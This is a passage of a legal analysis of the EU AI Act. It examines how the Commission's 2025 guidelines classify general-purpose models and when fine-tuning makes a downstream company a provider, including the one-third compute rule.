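The high-compute examples in the July guidelines all concern models that might fall outside the definition, except for one broadly trained language model. The Commission's example of a low-compute model is one trained on ordinary text with 10^22 FLOP that cannot perform a wide range of tasks. Both the criterion and the definition exclude it. If it could perform a wide range of tasks, it would be in scope despite its low compute, but the guidelines give no example of such a model.

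### The official examples

The Commission's main example of a general-purpose model is a language model trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The Commission then considers eight kinds of specialist model, all trained with the same amount of compute.

| What the developer trained the model to do | Output that matters for the criterion | Does the criterion point to general-purpose? |
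|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Text | Yes |
| Generate speech from text | Speech | Yes |
| Increase the resolution of images | Images | Yes |
| Fill in damaged or missing parts of images | Images | Yes |
| Play chess or video games | None of those listed | No |
| Model weather or physical systems | None of those listed | No |
| Generate music from text prompts, including lyrics | Speech, as sung lyrics | Yes |
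| Generate sound effects | Speech of poor quality | Yes |

The Commission concludes that each of the eight models is not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. This conclusion agrees with the criterion for the chess and weather models but overrides it for the other six.

The two image examples do not fit the final criterion very well, though this does not change how the models are classified. A model that sharpens a photograph takes an image as its input and need not be able to generate one from text, so it is unclear why the July criterion would indicate that it is general-purpose. The resolution example was already in the April draft, when the criterion covered image generation of any kind, and the Commission seems to have kept the old reasoning.

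The Commission's conclusion in each example is conditional. A model sold for transcription might be general-purpose if it could also answer questions and write summaries, because the Commission does not exempt transcription models as a category. What the developer trained a model to do is good evidence of what it can do, but it isn't conclusive. A company that wants to rely on one of these examples has to find out what its model does competently beyond the advertised use.

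The sound-effects model can produce speech, but what it says does not stay consistent over even a short conversation, so the Commission does not count this as competent use of language. The Commission does not ask whether further training on recorded conversations would make the speech coherent, or how much that would cost.

The other examples also depend only on displayed ability. The Commission never considers whether the transcription model has learned enough language to become a writing assistant, or whether the weather model could learn anything besides weather. Two models that transcribe equally well, and do nothing else well, would be classified the same way even if only one of them could become a chatbot after an hour of fine-tuning.

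Unlike the translator, none of these models was trained broadly and then narrowed. The translator generates text and slightly exceeds 10^23 FLOP, so the criterion indicates that it is general-purpose. If translation is all it does competently, it should be out of scope for the same reason as the transcription model. But it is more likely than a transcription model to have kept other abilities from its original training, and any that a prompt can bring out already count.

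### A protein model

Biology models are a hard case for the criterion because it emphasizes language. ESM3, for example, is a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still formally designate it as a model with systemic risk, partly because of the type of input and output it handles.

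Only a general-purpose model can belong to that class, so ESM3 would first have to meet the definition in Article 3(63). It exceeds the compute threshold tenfold, but it generates descriptions of proteins rather than ordinary language or pictures. It therefore doesn't meet the criterion and could qualify as general-purpose only as an exception.

One could argue for an exception because predicting a protein's structure, predicting its function and designing a new protein are distinct tasks with different uses. The weather example makes this harder to argue, because the Commission is willing to treat modelling "weather patterns or physical systems" as a narrow set of tasks, though that also depends on what the particular model can do. The Commission has not explained how to count tasks within a single science, and the answer could determine whether the provider of a powerful biology model has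 any duties under this part of the Act.

### The legal force of the guidelines

The guidelines do not bind companies. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could read Article 3(63) differently. A company can therefore argue that its model falls outside the definition even if the model meets the criterion, and a model that fails the criterion could still fall within the definition.

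The guidelines matter a good deal in practice because only the Commission can enforce the duties on model providers, and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on this interpretation. The Commission also promises to assess each case individually, so a company can't assume it will get a favourable ruling just because its product resembles one of the examples.

The guidelines published on 18 July 2025 were formally a draft. The Commission was to adopt them once they were translated into all the EU's languages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* now offers them in all 24 languages.

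The European Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines without changing the AI Act, in response to new technology, its experience of enforcement or a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. It has also committed to keep looking for other measures of generality that small companies could use easily, and may in future consider benchmark results when deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

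## Does EU law count what a specialist model could cheaply learn?

EU law probably does not count abilities that a specialist model could gain with a little fine-tuning, at least when a regulator classifies the model. The European Commission's examples depend on what a model can do when released, and the wording of the AI Act fits that approach fairly well. But the Act's definition does not mention fine-tuning, the Court of Justice has not yet interpreted it, and there are reasonable arguments for counting more than what a model can do at release.

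On a strict reading of Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose only if it can already perform a wide range of tasks competently. On a broad reading, the phrases "capable of" and "can be integrated" also cover abilities that a short round of fine-tuning would add. If the manual translator does nothing well except translate, the strict reading excludes it from the definition. The broad reading might well include it, because a customer could restore some of its old skills for a few dollars.

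### The wording

When "capable of" is followed by a particular skill, it normally means an ability that exists now. An employer who advertises for someone capable of speaking Hungarian does not want applicants who would still have to learn it. The phrase can also refer to potential, as when a teacher calls a pupil capable of great things. But the word "competently" also suggests a present ability, since competence is a standard for actual performance.

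Recital 98 also supports the strict reading. It repeats the two conditions of Article 3(63) for large models but omits the words "capable of", referring instead to models that "competently perform" many tasks. The drafters apparently saw little difference between the two wordings. In its guidelines, the European Commission likewise uses "not capable of", "not able to" and "can only" interchangeably to describe models limited to a narrow range of tasks.

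A supporter of the broad reading could reply that recital 98 treats a model's size and training as evidence of generality, without any test of what the model does. That makes more sense if the law covers potential abilities. Many freshly pretrained language models are poor assistants until their developers fine-tune them to follow instructions, yet nobody doubts that the large ones are general-purpose. This is a fair point, but prompting partly answers it. A freshly pretrained model will often perform a task if the prompt contains a few examples, and any ability a prompt can bring out already counts as displayed.

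The phrase "can be integrated" supports the broad reading less than it first seems to, because a model can be integrated without further training. Recital 97 uses separate wording for retraining: general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". If fine-tuning produces a new model, the added abilities most naturally belong to that model, not the original. This is probably the best textual argument for the strict reading, although the Commission does not treat every round of fine-tuning as producing a new model in the legal sense.

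Legislators could also have mentioned learning in the definition. They listed adaptability to new tasks among the criteria in Annex XIII for designating models with systemic risk. And when they banned certain systems that produce sexual images in July 2026, they referred expressly to "significant technical modification". The 2026 text is weaker evidence of what they meant by the definition, because it came two years later.

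### What happened to "can be adapted"

The idea that a model is general because people can adapt it came to EU law from Stanford University, where researchers coined the term "foundation model" in 2021 and gave fine-tuning as an example of adaptation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, added the related concept of a "general purpose AI system" to its version of the Act in December 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament redefined that concept and also added foundation models. The law firms Clifford Chance (2023) and Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) quote the Parliament's definition of a foundation model in the same words.

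| Text | Training | What makes the model general |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2021 | On broad data, generally using self-supervision at scale | It can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks |
| Parliament, June 2023 | On broad data at scale | It "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks", and its developer designed it to produce general output |
| Final Act, 2024 | Includes training on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale | It shows "significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing" many different tasks |

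The Parliament's text would have made the broad reading much easier to defend, but it would not have covered every adaptable specialist. A foundation model also had to be "designed for generality of output", and a model designed only to transcribe speech would not meet that requirement, however quickly it could learn something else. The word "adapted" is also ambiguous, because a company can adapt a model by writing new instructions or connecting it to a database, and the Parliament's definition, unlike Stanford's, did not mention fine-tuning.

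The new definition took shape at the end of the negotiations. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from December, already defines a general-purpose AI model. Its definition opens almost exactly as the final one does, by referring to training on a large amount of data using self-supervision. European Sources Online dates the informal agreement between Parliament and Council to 9 December. The final definition replaces "can be adapted to" with "capable of competently performing".

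"Self-supervision" appears in Stanford's definition and in the final Act, but not in the Parliament's definition. If the negotiators went back to Stanford's wording, they kept its description of training but replaced its description of adaptation, which would make it less likely that the adaptation wording was dropped by accident.

Even so, the omission is only weak evidence. The Court of Justice looks mainly at a provision's wording, context and purpose, and uses drafting history as supporting evidence. The negotiators replaced the whole definition rather than just deleting three words, and their talks were largely private. They may have wanted to exclude models that need more training, thought "capable of" covered the same ground, or wanted a stricter standard of performance without considering fine-tuning at all. The history makes the strict reading somewhat more likely, but it wouldn't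 be enough if the rest of the Act supported the opposite reading. California, by contrast, later adopted wording very close to the Parliament's.

### What the duties are for

The purpose of the rules is the best argument for the broad reading. The European Commission explains that companies further along the supply chain need to understand a model and its abilities, both to build on it and to meet their own obligations. A company that plans to retrain the translator needs this information at least as much as one that plans to use it unchanged. The copyright duties also support the broad reading, since a model narrowed to one task may have been trained on as many copyrighted books as a chatbot.

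The strict reading could also let a company avoid a provider's duties by narrowing a general model just before release and leaving its customers to undo the change with an hour of fine-tuning. Regulators could look for prompts that bring the missing abilities back, but this might not work if the narrowing was thorough.

On the other hand, the duties fall on the developer of the original model, who may have no say in what others do with it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the output of a customised model results from both the developer's work and the customiser's. They think the original developer should generally not be held responsible for risks that arise only from how someone else applies the model, with narrow exceptions such as a failure to warn of known limitations. Their argument is about responsibility and liability, not classification, but it would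 be odd to accept this principle and then make the translation company a provider because of what a customer might train its model to do.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, that adaptable models are a poor target for regulation because the risks of writing children's stories have little in common with those of screening job applicants, even if the same model does both. Rules for the model itself must then rely on features such as size and compute, which are poor indicators of any particular harm. If they are right, counting uses that nobody has yet trained the model for would move the rules even further from actual risks.

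### Legal certainty

Under the principle of legal certainty, people must be able to work out in advance what the law requires of them. Recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives this as a reason for defining general-purpose models clearly. The broad reading fits poorly with this principle because the Act doesn't specify a training budget. A short fine-tuning might mean $10 of computing or $10,000, with or without the cost of the examples. Results also depend heavily on the choice of examples, as Muennighoff and colleagues found, so two honest companies could test the same specialist model with the same budget and disagree about what it can learn.

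A model's status could also change without any change to the model. If researchers published a better fine-tuning method next year, the developer of an old specialist model might become the provider of a general-purpose one. The European Commission expects companies to estimate, before a large pretraining run begins, whether the result will be a general-purpose model. Companies can forecast how much compute they will use, but they would have great difficulty predicting what other people will manage to teach the finished model.

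The strict reading also leaves some uncertainty, because the Act doesn't set a minimum level of competence and a newly discovered prompt can reveal an ability the developer missed. But a company can test its finished model on a varied set of tasks and keep the results, which is much less work than exploring what every plausible round of training might add.

A more moderate version of the broad reading would count skills that are already in the model and need only light training to become reliable, but not skills that would have to be taught from new data. This version fits the word "capable" better and would deal with companies that narrow a model on purpose. A court would probably find it the most attractive version. But it would be hard to apply, because researchers are still refining the experiments needed to tell the two kinds of skill apart, and nothing in the Act suggests that a small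 company must run them.

### Specialised but still general

The Commission's answers on specialised models seem at first to treat those derived from general models as general-purpose more readily than those trained narrowly from the start. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, states that a model can still count as general-purpose when someone has built it for one job, or tuned it later, so that it is "particularly good at a specific task". The later European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* extends this to models that are particularly good at "a number of tasks in a specific domain". Under the July 2025 guidelines, however, a model trained specifically to transcribe speech falls outside the definition if transcription is all it does competently.

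A general model tuned for transcription might be general-purpose, while a model trained only for transcription is not, even if their transcripts are equally good. The abilities each model displays explain this difference well enough, without a rule about where the model came from. Tuning a model for one task doesn't usually remove its other abilities. A chatbot tuned on legal contracts can usually still write a poem, whereas a model trained only on recordings and their transcripts probably can't. A model's history is evidence about its other abilities, but the Commission's answer covers models "developed" for one task as well as those fine-tuned for it, so descent from a general model is not essential.

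Wang, Selbst and colleagues come close to defining general-purpose models by their origin. For them, the important feature is that the developer trained the model by self-supervision and without any particular task in mind. A fine-tuned model still relies on the same internal representation of language, so they class a general model as general even after someone has tuned it to make a single kind of prediction. On that view, the translator would remain general-purpose however narrow it became. This makes sense for their purposes, but recital 97 bases the definition on "functional characteristics", and the translator's function has changed.

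The Commission does treat everything a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as a single model, before and after release, and it mentions "fine-tuning for specialisation" as one possible stage of that development. It chose this approach because it found no good boundary between a minor update and a new model. So if a company sells a general chatbot and makes a translation version from it, that version is part of a model that is already general-purpose.

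The translation company is a harder case because it released only the narrow version. The broad abilities belonged to an earlier stage of what the Commission would consider the same model. The guidelines do not settle whether that stage can make the released product general-purpose. Since the definition excludes models used for development before they reach the market, it seems better to judge the company by what it released.

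### A hundred tasks, one at a time

Suppose a model can perform none of a hundred tasks but could learn any one of them in an hour. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, comes close to this. In pretraining it learned to fill in words missing from books and Wikipedia articles, and to judge whether one sentence followed another. Few customers would pay for either skill. For each task, Google's researchers added a small output layer to a fresh copy of the model and fine-tuned it, for instance to find the answer to a question in a passage or to pick out people's names. The tuned copies set records on 11 language tests, and each took at most about an hour to train on a single unit of Google's specialised hardware.

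Stanford researchers gave BERT as an example of a foundation model. It would be a strong candidate for a general-purpose model on the broad reading, which counts abilities a model could gain through fine-tuning. On the strict reading, which counts only what the model can already do, its range of tasks is very narrow. The wording of Article 3(63) favours the strict reading because it requires a single model to be capable of a wide range of tasks. Fine-tuning BERT separately for a hundred tasks produces a hundred models that each do one task, and none of them meets the definition.

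BERT displays a slightly wider range of abilities than this suggests. It can fill in "Paris" as the missing last word of a sentence about the capital of France, so it can answer some questions without further training. A company could also sell one frozen copy of BERT with a hundred adapters and switch between them as requests came in. Because the company would have trained the adapters before the sale, the package could perform all hundred tasks as released. If the adapters count as part of the model, even the strict reading might cover it.

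For BERT itself the Commission's rule of thumb gives a clear answer. The larger version has 340 million parameters and processed at most about 130 billion tokens in pretraining, so its training compute was at most

C = 6 × (3.4 × 10^8) × (1.3 × 10^11) ≈ 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

which is less than 1/300 of the threshold. As Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out, it also does not generate fluent new text. A much larger model of the same design could pass the compute threshold and still fail on its output. The quality that made BERT so useful, that people could cheaply tune it for almost any language task, has no place in the criterion.

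### Coding, transcription and genomes

A company might tune a general language model, trained with 10^24 FLOP, to write and repair software. The resulting coding model produces text, and its parent's training compute counts towards its own, so the indicative criterion suggests that it is general-purpose. That classification is usually right on the strict reading, because most such models can still explain a program in plain English, answer questions and summarise documents, and it is also right on the broad reading. The two readings differ only if the tuning went so far that the model returns only code. The result on the strict reading would then depend on the unresolved question of whether programming is itself a wide range of distinct tasks. The broad reading could avoid that question, because a little more training would probably restore the model's ability to respond in English.

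The Commission's transcription model also used 10^24 FLOP. On the strict reading, it is not general-purpose if it only transcribes well. On the broad reading, the answer depends on how the developer built it, which the Commission's example doesn't specify. A developer could train a model from scratch on recordings paired with transcripts, or teach a general language model to accept sound. The adapted language model probably keeps a good deal of hidden language ability, which an hour of fine-tuning might recover, while the model trained from scratch would have far more to learn. A regulator could not tell from the transcripts which design was used, and would need the training records or a fine-tuning experiment. If the adapted model still responds sensibly to written requests, however, no experiment is necessary, because those abilities already count on the strict reading.

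Suppose a laboratory trains the genome model, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9 trillion letters of DNA, using about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The training is self-supervised because the model learns to predict each letter from the ones before it. Read literally, recital 98 would therefore make the model general-purpose. But it generates DNA rather than language, so it does not meet the indicative criterion. The closest official example is the weather model, which the Commission does not count as general-purpose if it performs only a narrow set of tasks.

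As released, the genome model might continue a DNA sequence, estimate how unusual a mutation is and propose new sequences. A biologist with suitable data could quickly tune it to predict whether a mutation causes disease or how active a gene will be in the liver. Like BERT, it might gain dozens of abilities from a little extra training but would be very unlikely to become a chatbot. Those abilities would all be in biology, so the broad reading covers the model only if tasks within one science are distinct enough to make a wide range. The strict reading raises the same question about the tasks the model can already do, as it does for the protein model ESM3. Choosing between the readings would not settle the genome model's status until the Commission explains how to count tasks.

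### After the retraining

Suppose a start-up buys the transcription model, trains it into a competent all-round assistant and sells it in the EU under its own name. The new model displays generality, so it is general-purpose on either reading. The start-up is its provider under Article 3(3), which covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. On the strict reading, there is no reason to treat the transcription company as a provider retroactively.

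The guidelines complicate this, because the Commission wrote its rules on downstream modifiers for people who modify a model that is already general-purpose. If it applied the one-third rule to the start-up anyway, the conversion would have to use more than 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP to make the start-up a provider, over three times the compute that the Commission treats as a sign of generality in a new model. If the conversion used less, neither the start-up nor the transcription company would be a provider, and a general-purpose model would be on the EU market without one.

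The Commission can avoid this result. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Going from one task to many clearly changes a model's generality. Even more simply, the Commission could apply Article 3(3) directly and treat the start-up as the developer of a new general-purpose model.

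The start-up's duties are less clear. Recital 109 limits the duties of someone who fine-tunes "a model" to the fine-tuning itself. This is sensible when the original model is general-purpose, since its provider should already have met the other duties. But the transcription company never had to document its model or publish a summary of its training data. If the limit applied, the start-up would describe only the data it had added, and nobody would have to describe the original model's training data. If the full duties applied, the start-up might have to describe training that it did not carry out and may know little about.

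If the transcription company did the retraining itself, it would become the provider when it released the general version. According to the European Commission, a new release of a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 may still benefit from the extra time to comply, so the company might argue that the general version is the same model as before. The argument would probably fail, because the extra time is for general-purpose models that were on the market before that date, and the transcription model was not general-purpose.

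## When does fine-tuning make someone a provider in EU law?

EU law has one rule for people who change a high-risk AI system and another for people who change a general-purpose AI model. Under either rule, a customer can become a provider. The rule for systems, in Article 25 of the AI Act, depends largely on what the changed system is for. The Act has no equivalent rule for models, so the European Commission wrote one in its guidelines. That rule depends largely on how much computation the change took.

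### Changing a high-risk system

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk, or if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that did not have one. Either can happen without any training. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes a company that licenses a general chatbot to screen job applicants. The company prompts the chatbot with a job description and a batch of CVs, and the chatbot returns a ranked shortlist. The model's parameters do not change, but the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because recruitment is a high-risk use.

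The buyer who retrained the manual translator changed its parameters, but answering questions about washing machines is not a high-risk purpose, so Article 25 does not apply.

Whether a modification is substantial depends on the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before its provider can sell it. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that passed this check for ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE thinks this is probably a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate the changes. It is less sure about a retailer that only retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist.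 Lowering the cut-off may change the system's risks even though it changes no code or training data.

General-purpose systems usually have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline, so whether someone becomes a provider depends on whether they have given the system a high-risk purpose. An employee who asks the office chatbot to summarise CVs might have done so. CERRE warns that setting a low bar for this would turn many ordinary employers into providers. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions in June 2026.

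### The gap for models

Neither the Act's definition of a provider nor recital 97, which mentions fine-tuning models "into new models", indicates how much fine-tuning makes someone a provider. The gap may be due to haste. According to MLex's *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, negotiators developed the rules for models in the final weeks of the talks, and an official who helped draft the Act said there were "many 'Easter eggs' hidden in the text".

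Recital 109 limits the duties of someone who modifies a model to the modification itself. Taken literally, this could mean that everyone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model and sells the result is a provider, though with light duties. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, suggested a much narrower reading to MLex, in which fine-tuning might significantly shift the duties only if it gave the resulting application a high-risk purpose. That reading would bring the high-risk test, which is used for systems, into the rules for models.

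Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if they significantly change how general it is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission drew on its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules. Under that guide, a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" meant to alter its performance, purpose or type.

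The modified model must also still be general-purpose. The AI Office said this explicitly in its April 2025 draft, and the final guidelines imply it by referring to the provider of "the modified general-purpose AI model". A company that narrowed a chatbot until it could only translate would not become the provider of a general-purpose model, even though it had greatly changed the model's generality.

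### A third of the original compute

To make the test easier to apply, the Commission uses compute as an indicator. It considers a modifier to be a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the original training took

C = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

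so the threshold for a modifier is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes all the parameters on 100 million tokens uses

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10^8) = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP,

which is 50,000 times less than the threshold. If a rented processor sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the company's run takes a little over three hours and costs $10. A run at the threshold would go through 5 trillion tokens, take about 167,000 processor-hours and cost $500,000.

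The European Commission explains that the threshold is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed threshold would catch people who modify large models with less data. The April draft had a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Someone modifying the 8-billion-parameter model would have needed about 70 billion tokens to cross it, while someone modifying a 400-billion-parameter model would have needed only about 1.4 billion.

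Under the final rule, the number of parameters cancels out. A modifier that trains all the parameters crosses the threshold if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Training an adapter takes about a third less computation per token, so the modifier would have to use more than half as many tokens as the original developer.

The threshold treats large and small models alike, as the Commission intended, but it lets an outsider do more fine-tuning without becoming a provider if the original developer trained the model on more data. If an 8-billion-parameter model had been trained on 1.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, its threshold would be ten times lower.

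It is also not always clear which computation counts. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation can go towards generating the model's attempts at problems, and the guidelines do not specify whether those attempts contribute directly enough to the model's parameters to count.

### What changed after the April draft

The Commission replaced several rules between April and July 2025, besides the fixed threshold.

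| Situation | April draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Someone modifies an ordinary general-purpose model | Provider above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Provider above a third of the original compute |
| Someone modifies a model with systemic risk | Provider above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Provider above a third of the original compute |
| A modification takes an ordinary model's total past 10^25 FLOP | Modifier has systemic-risk duties if it knows, or should know, the original compute | No separate rule |
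| The original provider trains its own model further | A distinct model above the same fixed thresholds | Always the same model |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the change raised the threshold by a factor of about 70. The AI Office thought even the lower threshold would have affected few people. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, stated that no public model met the lower threshold. That seems doubtful for the largest open-weight models, because fine-tuning them on 1.4 billion tokens or fewer would have been enough to meet it.

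Dropping the rule on combined compute left a small gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and another company adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Under the April draft, the second company would have had to assess the model's systemic risks, because the original developer had never been obliged to. Under the July rule, the company does not count as a provider under the indicator, because 2 × 10^24 is less than a third of the original compute. The gap affects only originals trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. For smaller originals, any modification that takes the total past 10^25 also uses more than a third of the original compute.

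### When the original compute is unknown

Developers do not always publish how much compute they used to train a model. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

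These substitutes are usually stricter than the normal rule. If the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model kept the number of training tokens secret, the threshold would fall from 2.4 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventh as much. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the substitute would be 50 times lower than the true threshold. A developer's secrecy can therefore turn its customers into providers, although reaching even the lower threshold for the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 700 billion tokens and $70,000 of computing. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, outlines how developers and their customers can deal with such risks by contract.

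The guidelines also do not address chains of modifications. If one company adds 20 per cent to the original compute and another adds 20 per cent more, neither has passed the one-third threshold alone, but together they have. It is unclear whether the second company should compare its compute with the original developer's or with the total used on the model so far.

### Fine-tuning through an interface

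The one-third rule applies only to downstream modifiers, meaning people other than the original provider and those acting on its behalf. The modifier is easy to identify when a buyer downloads the weights and trains them, but harder to identify when a customer uploads examples to the developer's website and the training runs on the developer's servers.

The European Commission would decide case by case who modified the model, and a footnote in its guidelines suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The customer usually never receives the weights, which suggests that the developer is the modifier. In that case nobody would become a new provider, however long the training ran, because the developer's own modifications never create a new model. If the customer could take the tuned weights away, it would have a weaker argument that the developer had made the change.

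To decide who develops a model, the European Commission also looks at who is in charge under the contracts, who may not be the company that runs the training. By the same reasoning, a retailer that hired a contractor to fine-tune a downloaded model would probably be the modifier, even if none of its own staff had worked on the model.

### The original provider's own training

The Commission treats everything the original provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model, including work that others do on the provider's behalf. Only another large pretraining run starts a new model.

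Oddly, the same improvement can have different legal effects depending on who makes it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, described earlier, is far better at hacking than Kimi K3, from which Moonshot developed it. As long as the two share a pretraining run, they would count as one model under the AI Act, despite their different names. If an outside company had made the same improvement with 40 per cent of the original compute, it would have become the provider of a modified model.

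The European Commission chose this approach for legal certainty, but only "for now". The April draft had instead set a limit in FLOP, and a provider whose later training exceeded it would have had to document the resulting model separately.

The original provider already has duties for the model, which makes the difference in treatment less important. It must keep the documentation up to date, keep assessing systemic risk if the model has it, and keep a running total of the training compute. If later training takes the total past 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission, so retraining can move a model into a stricter class without making it a new model.

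### What the new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its modification. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. The company that spent $500,000 retraining the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, would not have to explain where the original 15 trillion tokens came from. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

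If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, starting with notifying the Commission. In April the AI Office had specified that the modifier should redo the risk assessment using whatever information about the original model was available. This information may be limited if the original developer is a competitor.

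A modifier that stays below the threshold may still have obligations as the provider of a system. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that modifiers typically adapt a model to a particular industry or job before building it into their own system. If that system screens job applicants, its provider must meet the high-risk requirements no matter how little it fine-tuned the model.

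Another worry was that someone who modified an older model might have to comply at once, even though providers of older models have until August 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published shortly before the final guidelines, suggested extending the transitional period to modified models. The final guidelines apply that period to a model's whole lifecycle, which does not include changes made by outsiders, so a modifier that crosses the threshold today probably gets no extra time.

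### Small runs with large effects

The obvious objection to the one-third rule is that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled their model's score on a mathematics competition with less than 1/15,000 of the pretraining compute, or less than 1/5,000 of the threshold. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis, includes fine-tuning among the issues in the wider scheme that may create loopholes for companies that want to avoid regulation. Sun and colleagues say part of the problem is that the Commission has not clearly defined an AI model, which leaves it uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all.

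The Commission's answer is mostly about burden and proportionality. It does not consider it necessary for every modification to create a new provider, and it wants tests that the many affected companies can easily check. A spokesperson told The Stack that many EU businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). The Commission also calls the one-third rule "primarily forward-looking", accepting that few modifications may meet the threshold now but expecting more to do so as people use more compute on them. It may change the rule as technology develops.

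The argument about burden is strong for models with systemic risk, because a small firm that spent $10 on fine-tuning could hardly carry out the safety testing expected of a leading developer. The argument is weaker for ordinary models, where the duties would cover only the modification and describing 100 million tokens of training data takes little work. Still, a lower threshold would impose that work on a very large number of people, many of whose changes would not interest a regulator.

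The Commission also argues that a modification above the threshold will probably have used a lot of data, which makes the copyright duties worthwhile. That is true, but small modifications can raise copyright questions too. A dataset of 100 million tokens would hold about 750 novels of 100,000 words each, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. A company could fine-tune a model on all of them without having to publish a summary of its training data under the AI Act, although copyright law would still apply.

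Other approaches would not rely on compute alone. Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test for substantial modifications. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring original developers to watch for dangerous fine-tuning and cut off customers who attempt it. Developers could monitor and cut off customers only while they controlled access to the model.

### Could a cheap modification still count?

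On paper, a $10 fine-tuning run that transformed a model's abilities could make whoever paid for it a provider. The Commission's underlying condition is a significant change in the model, and the one-third compute threshold is only indicative. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* also gives a significant change as the trigger and says that fine-tuning may cause one.

The Commission would probably hesitate to treat a company as a provider if its fine-tuning used less compute than the published threshold. The Commission expressly allows exceptions on either side of the 10^23 FLOP criterion for models, but it wrote no such exception for modifications. It also expected few modifications to qualify, which would make little sense if every impressive improvement made with little compute counted. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose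 AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission will judge each case individually and has not been specific about what makes a change significant. A start-up that had relied on the published threshold would have a good argument against a fine.

The Commission would have its strongest case for treating a fine-tuner as a provider if the fine-tuning changed the model's generality, for example by taking it from one task to many. A change in capabilities is harder to judge. Muennighoff and colleagues achieved a gain that was large for that test, but it would not obviously justify a new set of legal duties, and if it did, a great many hobbyists would be providers.

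Systemic risk is the hardest case, because removing the refusals from a powerful open-weight model is cheap and may make it much more dangerous. In April 2025 the AI Office assumed that no existing downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. Models have become far more capable since, so that assumption needs rechecking.

Even so, the Commission's reasoning suggests leaving responsibility for such changes with the original provider. It justifies transferring the full duties to a modifier by saying that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk. But a provider that releases a model's weights can foresee that people will remove its refusals, and can allow for this in its risk assessment. This reasoning does not extend to ordinary general-purpose models, whose providers have no duty to assess systemic risk. If a modification that used little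 compute made one of those models dangerous, the significant-change test might be the only way to give anyone that duty, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

### Enforcement in 2026

The one-third rule seems to have stayed the same in 2026. The European Commission repeated it, with the same substitute figures, in a set of answers current in April, and the July amendments to the Act did not change the duties of model providers.

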